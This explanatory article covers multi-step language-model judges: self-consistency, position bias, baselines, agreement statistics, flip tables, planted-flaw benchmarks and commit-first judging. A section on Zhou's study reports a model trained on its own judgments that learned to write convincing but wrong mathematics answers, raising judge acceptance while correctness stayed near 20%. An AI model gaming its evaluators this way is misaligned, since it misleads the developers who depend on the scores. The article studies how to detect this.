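# Multi-step judging: making language-model evaluators more reliable by running them in several passes

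## What a language-model judge is, and what it means to judge in several steps

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually an answer that another language model wrote. The judge receives a question, the answer and instructions about what to look for, and it returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Most judges reach their verdict in a single call to the model. Multi-step judging uses several calls. For example, one call might list the specific flaws in an answer, and a later call might use that list to score the whole answer. People do this because verdicts from a single call are often wrong, and often change when someone runs the same judge again. It is harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the steps themselves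 and how much comes from the extra information or computation that comes with them.

Language-model judges became popular because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only compare a text's wording with that of a reference text. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. A judge takes its criteria in plain language and works much faster than a human rater.

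Language-model judges are now used for more purposes. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing models, providing reward signals for reinforcement learning, filtering synthetic training data, and evaluating models before deployment. A bad verdict does different damage in each. On a leaderboard, it may swap two neighbouring models. In training, the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A release decision often depends on whether a score clears a threshold, so a judge that scores everything too generously can let a bad model through even if it ranks models perfectly.

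### Scoring one response, comparing two

Li and colleagues break the judge's input into four parts: the response being judged, the type of evaluation, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer (a solution the evaluator trusts). The output can include a verdict, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the response.

A judge can score each response alone, compare two and name the better one, or rank a whole list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the first two. Comparing every pair of systems takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (20 systems make 190 pairs). Scoring takes fewer judgments, but it may miss a small difference between two good answers, and scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model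 changes.

The two formats can also give contradictory results. A judge may score one response 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. Its preferences can also conflict with each other, as when it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 questions with deliberately close answers. The judges often named a winner, even though the average scores they gave the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. A preference is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems.

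### How often a judge disagrees with itself

A judge's consistency is easy to confuse with its accuracy. Consistency is how often the judge returns the same verdict on the same input. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, its verdicts match labels that people have reason to trust, usually from human experts. Measuring consistency doesn't require labels, which is probably why it attracts so much attention.

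In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how consistently language-model judges agree with themselves. They ran three openly available models three times each on the same material, with the same prompt and settings. The material came from three benchmarks. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. On SummEval, it scores summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions from Zheng and colleagues, it picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie; the study used 761 comparisons that at least two people had also rated. Self-agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. By convention, 0.8 counts as good.

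| Judge | Self-agreement on SummaC | Self-agreement on MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | SummaC accuracy, majority of three | SummaC accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8 on either benchmark. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. On SummEval, consistency depended heavily on the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency. Increasing the number of runs to as many as ten did not change these findings.

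The accuracy columns show balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. A majority vote over three runs beat a single run by one to two and a half points. Switching off sampling, so that the model always produces its most probable output, made the judges perfectly repeatable, but accuracy dropped by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy. Since the drops are no larger than the ordinary spread between runs, it is safer to conclude only that perfect consistency did not improve accuracy.

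These were 2024 and 2025 models, and MT-Bench is a hard test of stability. Its human raters agreed with one another at an alpha of only 0.48, so many of the comparisons may have no right answer. Newer judges still vary, though. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language-model judge made 82 rubric judgments twice and gave the same answer both times on 71 of them, or 86.6%. Variation of this size hardly matters when the systems being compared are far apart, but it matters a good deal near the top of a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports judge noise about as large as the gaps between neighbouring ranks.

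### What repetition fixes

The obvious remedy is to run the judge more often and average. To see how far that goes, suppose that each score is the true quality of the response, plus a fixed error *b* that the judge makes every time, plus a random error with variance σ² that changes from run to run. If someone averages *n* independent runs, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n.

More runs shrink the second term towards zero. They do nothing to the first.

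*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimates the size of both random and fixed errors. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese-language school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The variance between repeated runs averaged 1,877, which means a typical random error of about 43 points for one run and 25 for the mean of three. Fixed errors could be far larger. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points below the human reference and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above it, a gap of 219 points between two judges that ranked the essays about equally well. Averaging more runs would reduce the random error but still leave Sonnet's scores 189 points too low.

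Measuring a judge's fixed error on a few human-scored examples and subtracting it corrects only the part that is the same for every essay. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays, and the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because each judge also misjudged particular essays in its own way, and did so consistently. Some of the remaining error came from the human scores, which were taken from websites that correct practice essays. Verdicts such as pass and fail have the same problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from copies of the same judge were strongly correlated, so a majority vote mostly repeated the shared mistake.

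A judge can therefore be almost perfectly consistent and still bad. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, 16 of them for both self-agreement and position bias, which is the tendency to favour whichever answer stands first (or second) in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement of 0.992. But when it saw every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness, its agreement with the labels was 0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias and scored 0.875 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not carry over to judges that reason before answering.

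Multi-step judging can help here. Asking the same question again mostly reproduces the same blind spot, but asking a different one, such as "which sentence is wrong, and what shows it?", might not. However, a listing or checking step can also have a systematic error, which then carries into the later steps.

### When several calls count as several steps

Many procedures call a model more than once without being multi-step in any meaningful sense. The clearest boundary comes from a survey by You and colleagues of "agentic" judges, a broad class that includes judges that use search engines and run code. The survey sets two conditions. At least one operation must obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgment using another check's findings, and a later assessment or the verdict itself must use the result. Repeating an overall score meets neither condition, so voting alone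 does not count, even if each voter is assigned a different persona.

The survey also writes the process as a formula. The process has a state, which holds the response, the instructions and everything found so far. A policy picks an action based on the state, such as "list the flaws" or "run the code". The action returns an observation, which an update rule adds to the state, and the cycle starts again. When the cycles end, a final function derives the verdict from the state. The policy can be a fixed script or can choose each action based on earlier observations, and the number of cycles can be fixed or open. A single-pass judge produces its verdict directly from the response and instructions, without this cycle.

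In the procedures covered here, a judge works in several steps only if the prompt of its last call depends on what the earlier calls returned. Otherwise, the judge has just repeated itself. For example, Zheng and colleagues used the standard remedy for position bias, which calls the judge twice with the two answers in opposite orders and declares a winner only if both calls agree. This counts as one step because neither call sees the other's result. Written reasoning inside a single call is also excluded, even when the model lists flaws and changes its mind. That exclusion is a little awkward, because a model that reasons at length may do much of the same work. Meeting the definition does not guarantee good judgments, and the survey's own comparison found uneven gains from agentic judging.

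Multi-step judging is different from judging a multi-turn conversation, which can be done in one call because "multi-turn" describes the conversation being evaluated. Zheng and colleagues tried splitting their two-turn conversations over two prompts and found that the judge then had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply. They instead put both complete conversations into a single prompt, which is single-pass judging of a multi-turn response.

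### One flawed answer, judged twice over

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example of the difference. A story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. It ends with "Thank you king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarise the setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, but does not mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

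The answer and its flaw are real, but the verdicts below are invented for illustration. A single-pass judge might give the summary 4 out of 5 and comment that it is clear and identifies the kingdom and the main character. The comment is true, but nothing in the prompt told the judge to look for what the summary left out.

A two-pass procedure first asks only for flaws, each with a location, a type, a severity and the evidence:

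| Location | Type | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Omission: the setting is a video game | Major | The story's last line names Minecraft |
| Second sentence | Error: calls the king active | Minor | The story calls the king quiet |

The second call receives the story, the answer and this list, and scores the whole answer again. It might return 2 out of 5 because the answer is meant to summarize the setting but fails to identify it. This verdict is better, and a reader can see the reasons for it.

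The list is also wrong to fault the word "active". The king is quiet, but the story also says "Whenever something needs to be done I see him doing it", so "active" is fair. Two-pass judging has fixed the old problem but introduced a new source of error.

Most multi-step judges combine four kinds of step, and all of them fit this example.

- **Preparing a standard.** Before it sees the answer, the judge writes its own summary of the setting, or a marking scheme that says what a good summary must mention. If "Minecraft" is in the standard, the omission is hard to overlook.
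- **Listing flaws.** This is the first pass above. It turns a general impression into separate claims that someone can test.
- **Checking flaws.** A further call takes one listed flaw at a time and asks whether it is real. Here it should keep the first and strike out the second.
- **Reconsidering the verdict.** The judge sees its earlier verdict, with or without new findings, and decides whether to change it. A change from wrong to right is a corrective flip and a change from right to wrong is a harmful flip. The step helps only if the first kind outnumbers the second.

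A single call that asked for the flaws and the score together might have reached 2 out of 5 at half the cost. Only a controlled comparison can show whether it would.

### Where the steps came from

The separate steps are older than the term "LLM-as-a-judge". In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to say whether an answer contains a flaw, name the flaw, judge whether a given criticism is valid and helpful, and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. The model had to produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect, so the third task was needed to sort the good criticisms from the bad. The aim was to help human evaluators, who found about 50% more flaws with the model's assistance. However, the researchers saw no clear trend of larger models closing the gap between detecting that an answer was bad and naming what was wrong with it. A judge that relies on a list of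 flaws may therefore miss something that an overall score would have picked up.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it in response, repeating this up to four times. The method improves the answer, whereas a judge would improve the verdict, but it relies on the same ability to find faults. On dialogue, preference for GPT-4's output rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in finding faults, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

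A few months later, Zheng and colleagues made single-pass judging credible by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, with ties left out, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. They also tested an early two-step judge. GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics, even on problems it could solve, because the answers it was shown misled it. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, within the same call, but in many cases it still copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and then received its own solution as a reference. Twenty trials are too few to settle much, and the difference between 6 and 3 could easily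 be luck.

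## How to test whether extra steps make a judge more reliable

Testing whether extra steps help requires several versions of the judge and far more than the twenty trials that Zheng and colleagues ran. The steps, in order, are to collect labelled responses, check how much people agree on the labels, choose the versions to compare, choose the measures, and count the verdicts that changed.

### Labels, and how far people agree on them

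The labels can come from experts, an answer key, or someone who planted flaws in the responses. The tester should split the responses into two sets, using one to write and adjust the prompts and saving the other for testing the final prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 200 responses. If the prompts err independently, the best will score about 85% by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. But it can still favor a multi-step judge over the baseline, because the multi-step judge has more prompts to adjust and the baseline may not have been tuned at all.

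Every version also needs the same scoring rules. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, runs all its systems on the same held-out items and reads their outputs by the same rules. A procedure with five calls has more chances to produce an unreadable verdict than a single call does, so dropping those cases hides a drawback of the extra steps.

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with experts is usually compared with how well the experts agree among themselves. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, measured both on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators (an agreement score, defined below, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.801. Of 54 language-model judges, 27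 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or slightly better. The best reached 0.813. Extra steps can improve agreement by almost nothing on a task like that.

Human agreement is therefore only a rough upper limit, since a consistent judge can agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with one another. An average of nine people's scores is steadier than any one person's, so anyone who compares a judge with that average should also compare each person with the average of the other eight. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports the reliability of a single reviewer and of the pooled mean separately. Wrong labels are especially harmful when testing whether a second pass helps, because if the label is wrong and the second pass moves the judge to the right verdict, the test records a harmful flip.

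### What to compare the procedure with

When a multi-step judge beats a plain single-pass judge, the steps are only one possible explanation. Each of the versions below removes another.

| Version of the judge | What it receives | What a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Good single pass | The response and a carefully written prompt | The gain came from comparing with a bad prompt |
| Same information, one pass | Also any reference answer, marking scheme or flaw instructions that the steps use | The information did the work |
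| Same number of calls, as votes | The single-pass prompt, run repeatedly with sampling on | Averaging out random error did the work |
| Neutral second pass | Its own first verdict and a request to reconsider, with no new findings | Any second look would have helped |

In the Minecraft example, the one-pass version of the flaw-listing judge would be prompted to list the flaws and then give the score in a single call. The voting version matters because voting alone can help. Haldar and Hockenmaier gained one to two and a half points from three runs. Calls differ in length, so matching the total number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is fairer than matching the number of calls.

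Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, used a neutral second pass as a control. They gave models yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They stored the first answer and started each branch of the test from it. In one branch, they only asked the model to reconsider using the excerpt. In another, they also told it that an assistant specialised in the field had given the opposite answer. GPT-4o-mini changed 18.4% of its answers when told of the disagreement and 3.4% when only asked to reconsider. Tests of judges would also benefit from reusing one stored first answer in every branch, because any difference between the branches must then come from the second pass.

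### Measuring agreement and error

Percentage agreement flatters a judge when most responses deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the share of responses on which the two raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 responses. A judge also passes 90, and it agrees with the experts on 84 passes and 4 fails. Po is 0.88, Pe is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. A judge that passes everything would agree with the experts more often, on 90 responses, but its κ would be 0.

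Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". The gap depends on the mix of good and bad responses, so kappas from different test sets are hard to compare. As a rough guide, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, since both kinds of judge can get the same value.

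On a scale from 1 to 10, plain kappa treats 7 against 8 as just as bad as 1 against 10. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every judge score with every expert score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this measure to check a judge's graded scores against those of five experts, and compares the result with the ten kappas between pairs of those experts.

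Two simpler measures stay in the units of the scale. If J is the judge's score, H is the human score and N is the number of responses, then

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |J − H|

signed error = (1/N) Σ (J − H)

Suppose experts give four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of 10, and three judges score the same four.

| Judge | Scores | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Signed error |
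|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | +2 |
| Erratic | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the same for all three judges. Signed error shows the lenient judge's bias but is zero for the other two, because their errors cancel. The lenient judge has a perfect correlation even though it scores every response two points too high. Those extra points don't affect a ranking, but with a pass mark of 7, the third response passes when it should fail, which is why *BenGER* also reports kappa on the pass-or-fail decision.

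Weighted kappa works best on this example, but it combines leniency and scatter into one number. It also rises when the test set includes more very good and very bad responses, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. It therefore makes sense to report the signed error alongside it. Subtracting two points completely corrects the lenient judge's scores, so extra steps aren't needed for that.

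Repeat consistency is the share of responses on which every run returns the same verdict:

repeat consistency = (responses with identical verdicts in all runs) / N

If three runs give the same verdict on 8 of 10 responses, the judge's self-agreement is 80%. This figure falls as the number of runs grows. A judge that gives its usual pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time will agree with itself on 82% of responses over two runs and 73% over three. Each repeat run of a multi-step judge has to start from the first call, because repeating only the last call hides any variation in the flaw list made earlier.

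All three judges in the table could have a repeat consistency of 100%. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B came close to perfect consistency, giving the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. Its mean absolute error was 27.7 points and its signed error was +23.0, so most of the error came from scoring too high. Qwen 2.5 7B did a little better, with a correlation of 0.340, a mean absolute error of 18.6 and a signed error of +9.5. Noisy labels can't explain these errors, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Both judges are weak by current standards, and the responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so errors this large may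 not carry over to newer judges.

### Counting what the second pass fixes and breaks

The measures so far each describe a single version of the judge. A better way to compare two versions is to match their verdicts on the same responses and count how many differ.

Let p be the accuracy of the single pass. The second pass corrects a share c of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share h of the right ones. Wrong verdicts make up 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)c to the accuracy and spoiled verdicts take away ph:

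change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − ph

The second pass therefore helps only if h is below c(1 − p)/p. This limit falls from c/4 at p = 0.8 to c/9 at p = 0.9, so the second pass has to be more selective when the first is better.

The results from Tang and Lin show how demanding this condition is. GPT-4o-mini began with 87.0% of its answers right, so it had to change wrong answers 6.7 times as readily as right ones to break even. When the supposed specialist disagreed, it changed 28.2% of its wrong answers and 16.9% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.7, and accuracy fell by 11 points. The neutral request to reconsider also lowered accuracy, by about 1.4 points, because the model changed 7.7% of its wrong answers and 2.8% of its right ones. These models were answering questions, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge.

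Changing a wrong verdict always corrects it when the only options are pass and fail. But with three options, a judge can replace one wrong verdict with another, for example by switching from A to a tie when B is better, so c should include only the changes that end in the right verdict.

Suppose the first pass judges 160 of 200 responses correctly. The second pass then corrects 12 of the 40 errors but changes 10 of the 160 right verdicts to wrong ones.

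| | Right after second pass | Wrong after second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after first pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Wrong after first pass | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Here c is 30% and h is 6.25%, just under the limit of 7.5%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the rise. It excludes the 178 responses that stayed right or stayed wrong, and assumes that each of the other 22 changes was equally likely to help or harm. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would happen 83% of the time, so the test gives no reason to think that the second pass helps.

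With 22 changes, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5 to meet the usual threshold for significance, which is that chance would produce a split that uneven less than 5% of the time. With more data and the same rates, the one-point gain would become significant at about 4,200 responses. A more lopsided split needs far fewer responses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 items, 8 fixes and 1 break, and chance would produce a split that uneven only 4% of the time.

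Test sets of a few hundred responses can detect large gains but miss small ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias in judges, used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. It estimates that roughly 40 to 50 verdicts must change for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real. That assumes a fairly uneven split, with around 32 changes for the better and 13 for the worse, which is a gain of nearly five percentage points.

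McNemar's test also assumes that the responses are independent, so three runs of a judge on one response can't be counted as three responses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a test of judges on clinical notes, first reduces repeat runs to a majority verdict. It also groups notes from the same consultation, since they share a transcript. When many versions of a judge are compared, one will eventually show a significant difference by luck. *LLMAdBench* addresses this with the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

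A second pass may also help on some tasks and hurt on others. In simulations for *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in clinical AI agents, McNemar's test could barely detect effects that alternated in direction from case to case. Separate flip tables for each type of task, such as mathematics or writing, can reveal such a pattern if the tester chooses the categories in advance.

### A debate judge and its baselines

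The choice of baseline can decide the result of a comparison. One example is SAMRE, a judge based on debate. Two language models act as advocates, each instructed to argue for one of two answers. A judge model scores both arguments and gives feedback, and the advocates argue again. The average score over the rounds decides the winner. The original paper reported gains of roughly 6 to 8% over a single-pass judge.

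In *Challenging SAMRE*, Tyler Burleigh (2025) suspected that the single-pass judge had a poor prompt. The prompt required scores from 1 to 20 before any explanation and had the model add them up. It also included a criterion about answering the opponent's points, although neither answer had an opponent, and the instruction "Don't overthink!" Burleigh's new prompt required a short analysis before each score and used a scale from 1 to 10, and ordinary code added up the scores. Burleigh then ran all three judges with GPT-4o mini on 300 comparisons from MT-Bench, giving the new single-pass judge as many scoring rounds as the debate had used.

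| Judge | Agreement with people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Original single-pass prompt | 62.8% | 0.321 |
| Debate | 67.0% | 0.369 |
| Rewritten single-pass prompt | 68.4% | 0.411 |

The debate beat the original prompt by 4.2 points, and the rewritten prompt beat the original by 5.6. Anyone who had compared only the debate and the original prompt would have credited the debate with a gain that a better prompt could produce alone.

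It is less clear that the rewritten prompt is better than the debate. Burleigh reports no significance test, and 1.4 points is a net difference of about four comparisons. Even if the two judges had differed on only those four, all in favour of the new prompt, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The debate used far more computation, though, since each of its rounds takes four calls and the single-pass judge takes one. Repeating the single-pass calls can't have added much either, because Burleigh had switched sampling off.

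Two mistakes in the code make these results harder to interpret. The original prompt has the word "question" where the question itself should be, so that judge scored answers without seeing the question, and the gap between the two single-pass prompts exaggerates what better wording can do. A similar mistake kept the advocates from receiving their own earlier arguments, which may have hurt the debate's performance. A version posted a week earlier, *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method* (2025), reported a wider gap between the single pass (alpha of 0.364) and the debate (0.215). But its published code scores the debate with the baseline prompt, which leaves out the advocates' arguments. Checking what each call receives can matter more than the choice of statistic.

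Burleigh tested SAMRE without a jury, but its inventors, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), also tried versions in which a jury of language models reads the debate and votes. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* reports 72.5% accuracy on MT-Bench for a single judge and 85.1% for a one-round debate with five jurors. In a test of the separate parts, going from one juror to five added 8.8 points, and giving the jurors different personas added another 3.8. None of the four versions in that test has five jurors vote without a debate, so it can't show whether the debate contributes anything. The multi-round version uses 4,650 tokens per comparison, enough for five independent votes from the single judge, which uses 850.

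A flip table would have helped here too. Harrasse and colleagues write that the multi-round debate improves on the one-round debate in 28% of cases and, in only 4%, fails where the one-round debate is right. If both figures were counts of verdicts, the accuracies would differ by 24 points. They differ by 1.2, so "improves" must mean something other than correcting a wrong verdict.

### Test sets with planted flaws

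If the labels record only which answer is better, a tester can't tell whether the judge found the flaw in the worse one. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and a multi-step judge can list an imaginary flaw and still pick the better answer. If the tester plants the flaw, they know where it is and can check whether the judge found it.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is such a test. Each item is a pair of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same source material, taken from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn. The flaw is one of seven types, including contradicting an earlier claim, inventing an answer that the source doesn't contain, forgetting an instruction and refusing a question that the source answers. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn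 and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. If the conversations had five turns, a random guess would succeed once in 70 tries.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the good and bad conversations separately from matching plans. Copying a good conversation and inserting a flaw would have been easier, but a judge could then find the flaw just by comparing the texts. Both conversations put the assistant in a situation that could lead to the same flaw. To test for invented answers, for example, the user in both asks a question that the source doesn't answer, and the assistant in the good conversation says so. Automatic checks then test whether the plans make sense, whether the flaw appears only in the intended turn, and whether the source supports every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed.

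The researchers dropped 118 of these because all the judges got them right or all got them wrong. They then inspected 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and found 17 with an ambiguous or wrong label, mostly among the hardest pairs. They removed those 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest (34 pairs), which left 652. Some bad labels probably remain, because if the sample was typical, about 80 of the uninspected pairs also had an ambiguous or wrong label, and the 5% cut could have removed at most 34 of them.

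Tang and colleagues used the test to rate 21 single-pass judges on the Elo scale from chess, treating each item as an opponent that a judge beats by getting all three parts right. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success on the same item. Ratings ranged from 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b. A stronger model isn't always a better judge: Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh with 1,510, well below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,706. The weaker judges tended to label everything as evasion, and the worst of them used that label 41.6 percentage points more often than it was correct. The ranking barely changed when judges no longer had to name the type of flaw, but a wrong type could still cause errors in a later step that relies on the flaw list.

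The choice of model to plant the flaws also affects the results. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of conversations it had written. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. A fair test of a multi-step judge should therefore use flaws planted by a model that none of the compared versions uses.

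Tang and colleagues also tried to improve Opus 4.7 with four new prompts, which added hints about the flaw types, an explicit comparison, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability and that users should switch judges. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. Each prompt also used a single call, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate steps would have helped.

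Every RankJudge pair contains exactly one flaw, so the test can't measure how often a judge reports a flaw in a response that has none. Judges that list flaws are prone to this error. The clinical test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* pairs each flawed note with a clean version, so any omission a judge reports in the clean version is a false alarm.

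## Preparing an answer or a marking scheme before reading the response

Everything in a language model's prompt influences each token it writes, so a judge that reads a response before working out the right answer may be biased towards the response's answer, especially if its reasoning is persuasive. GPT-4 did this when Zheng and colleagues had it grade mathematics. The obvious remedy is to set a standard before the judge reads the response. If the task has one right answer, the standard can be the judge's own solution. If an incomplete response can earn partial credit, the judge needs a marking scheme that lists what earns and loses points on that task.

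### Solving the task first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested judges on answers that a model, Qwen3-4B, had learned to make convincing. The model wrote four answers to each of its practice problems in school mathematics and judged them itself, without reference answers. Training then pushed it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou limited the length of the model's reasoning so that it would make plenty of mistakes. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

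Zhou then had Qwen3-4B judge the trained model's answers in several ways.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the response | 90.6% |
| Scores the response, with an instruction to solve the problem first | 71.9% |
| Writes down its own answer, then compares, with the response in view throughout | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the response, then compares | 1.0% |

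The two middle figures come from a smaller set of 128 problems. About 90 of the answers in that set were wrong, so 1.2% is a single answer.

The third method is commit-first judging. The judge must write "My answer:" and an answer before it makes any comparison, and it accepts the response only if the two answers match. Hiding the response made almost no difference. With the response in view, the judge still wrote the right answer 97% of the time, so reading a wrong answer first did little to harm its own solution. The judging errors seem to come from letting the judge give a score without first writing an answer that the score must follow.

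Zhou attributes the drop from 71.9% to 1.2% to the commitment alone, but other things changed too. The matching rule determines the verdict, whereas the judge in the second row set the score itself and could still rationalize a high one. The output format may also matter. Zhou's ordinary judge had to return a structured output of at most 256 tokens, with the score listed first. If the second judge used the same format, as Zhou's description suggests, it could not write out a solution before giving its score. A fairer baseline would have allowed this.

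The matching rule does give the method a useful guarantee. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the response. The judge can then accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong responses accepted ≤ 1 − a

where a is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them, which puts the limit at 7%. The judge in the second row exceeded that limit tenfold, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and comparing answers. The commit-first judge stayed well below the limit because two wrong solutions to a problem usually give different numbers. If the judge and the model it grades tend to make the same mistakes, the rate will be closer to the limit. The guarantee also says nothing about right responses, which the judge rejects whenever its own answer is wrong. In Zhou's test without the response in view, the judge accepted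 97% of the right ones.

Using the extra computation for more judges helped much less. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it, but 65% of the wrong answers still passed, on average over three training runs.

Programs are harder to compare than numbers, because two correct programs can look quite different. Zhou tried commit-first judging on programming problems, where a judge had to pick the best of 16 candidate programs. Zhou measured how much more often the judge passed its pick than hidden tests did. For Qwen3-8B, committing first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 23. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

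### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Commercial and open-source evaluation tools have not adopted the method. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 27 judge configurations that ship with eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Three were for subjective tasks, where an answer written in advance has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the response already in view. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a typing error that had been copied along with it. Gozel considers this instruction ineffective, based on Zhou's 71.9% figure, though that figure comes from one small model judging answers trained to fool it.

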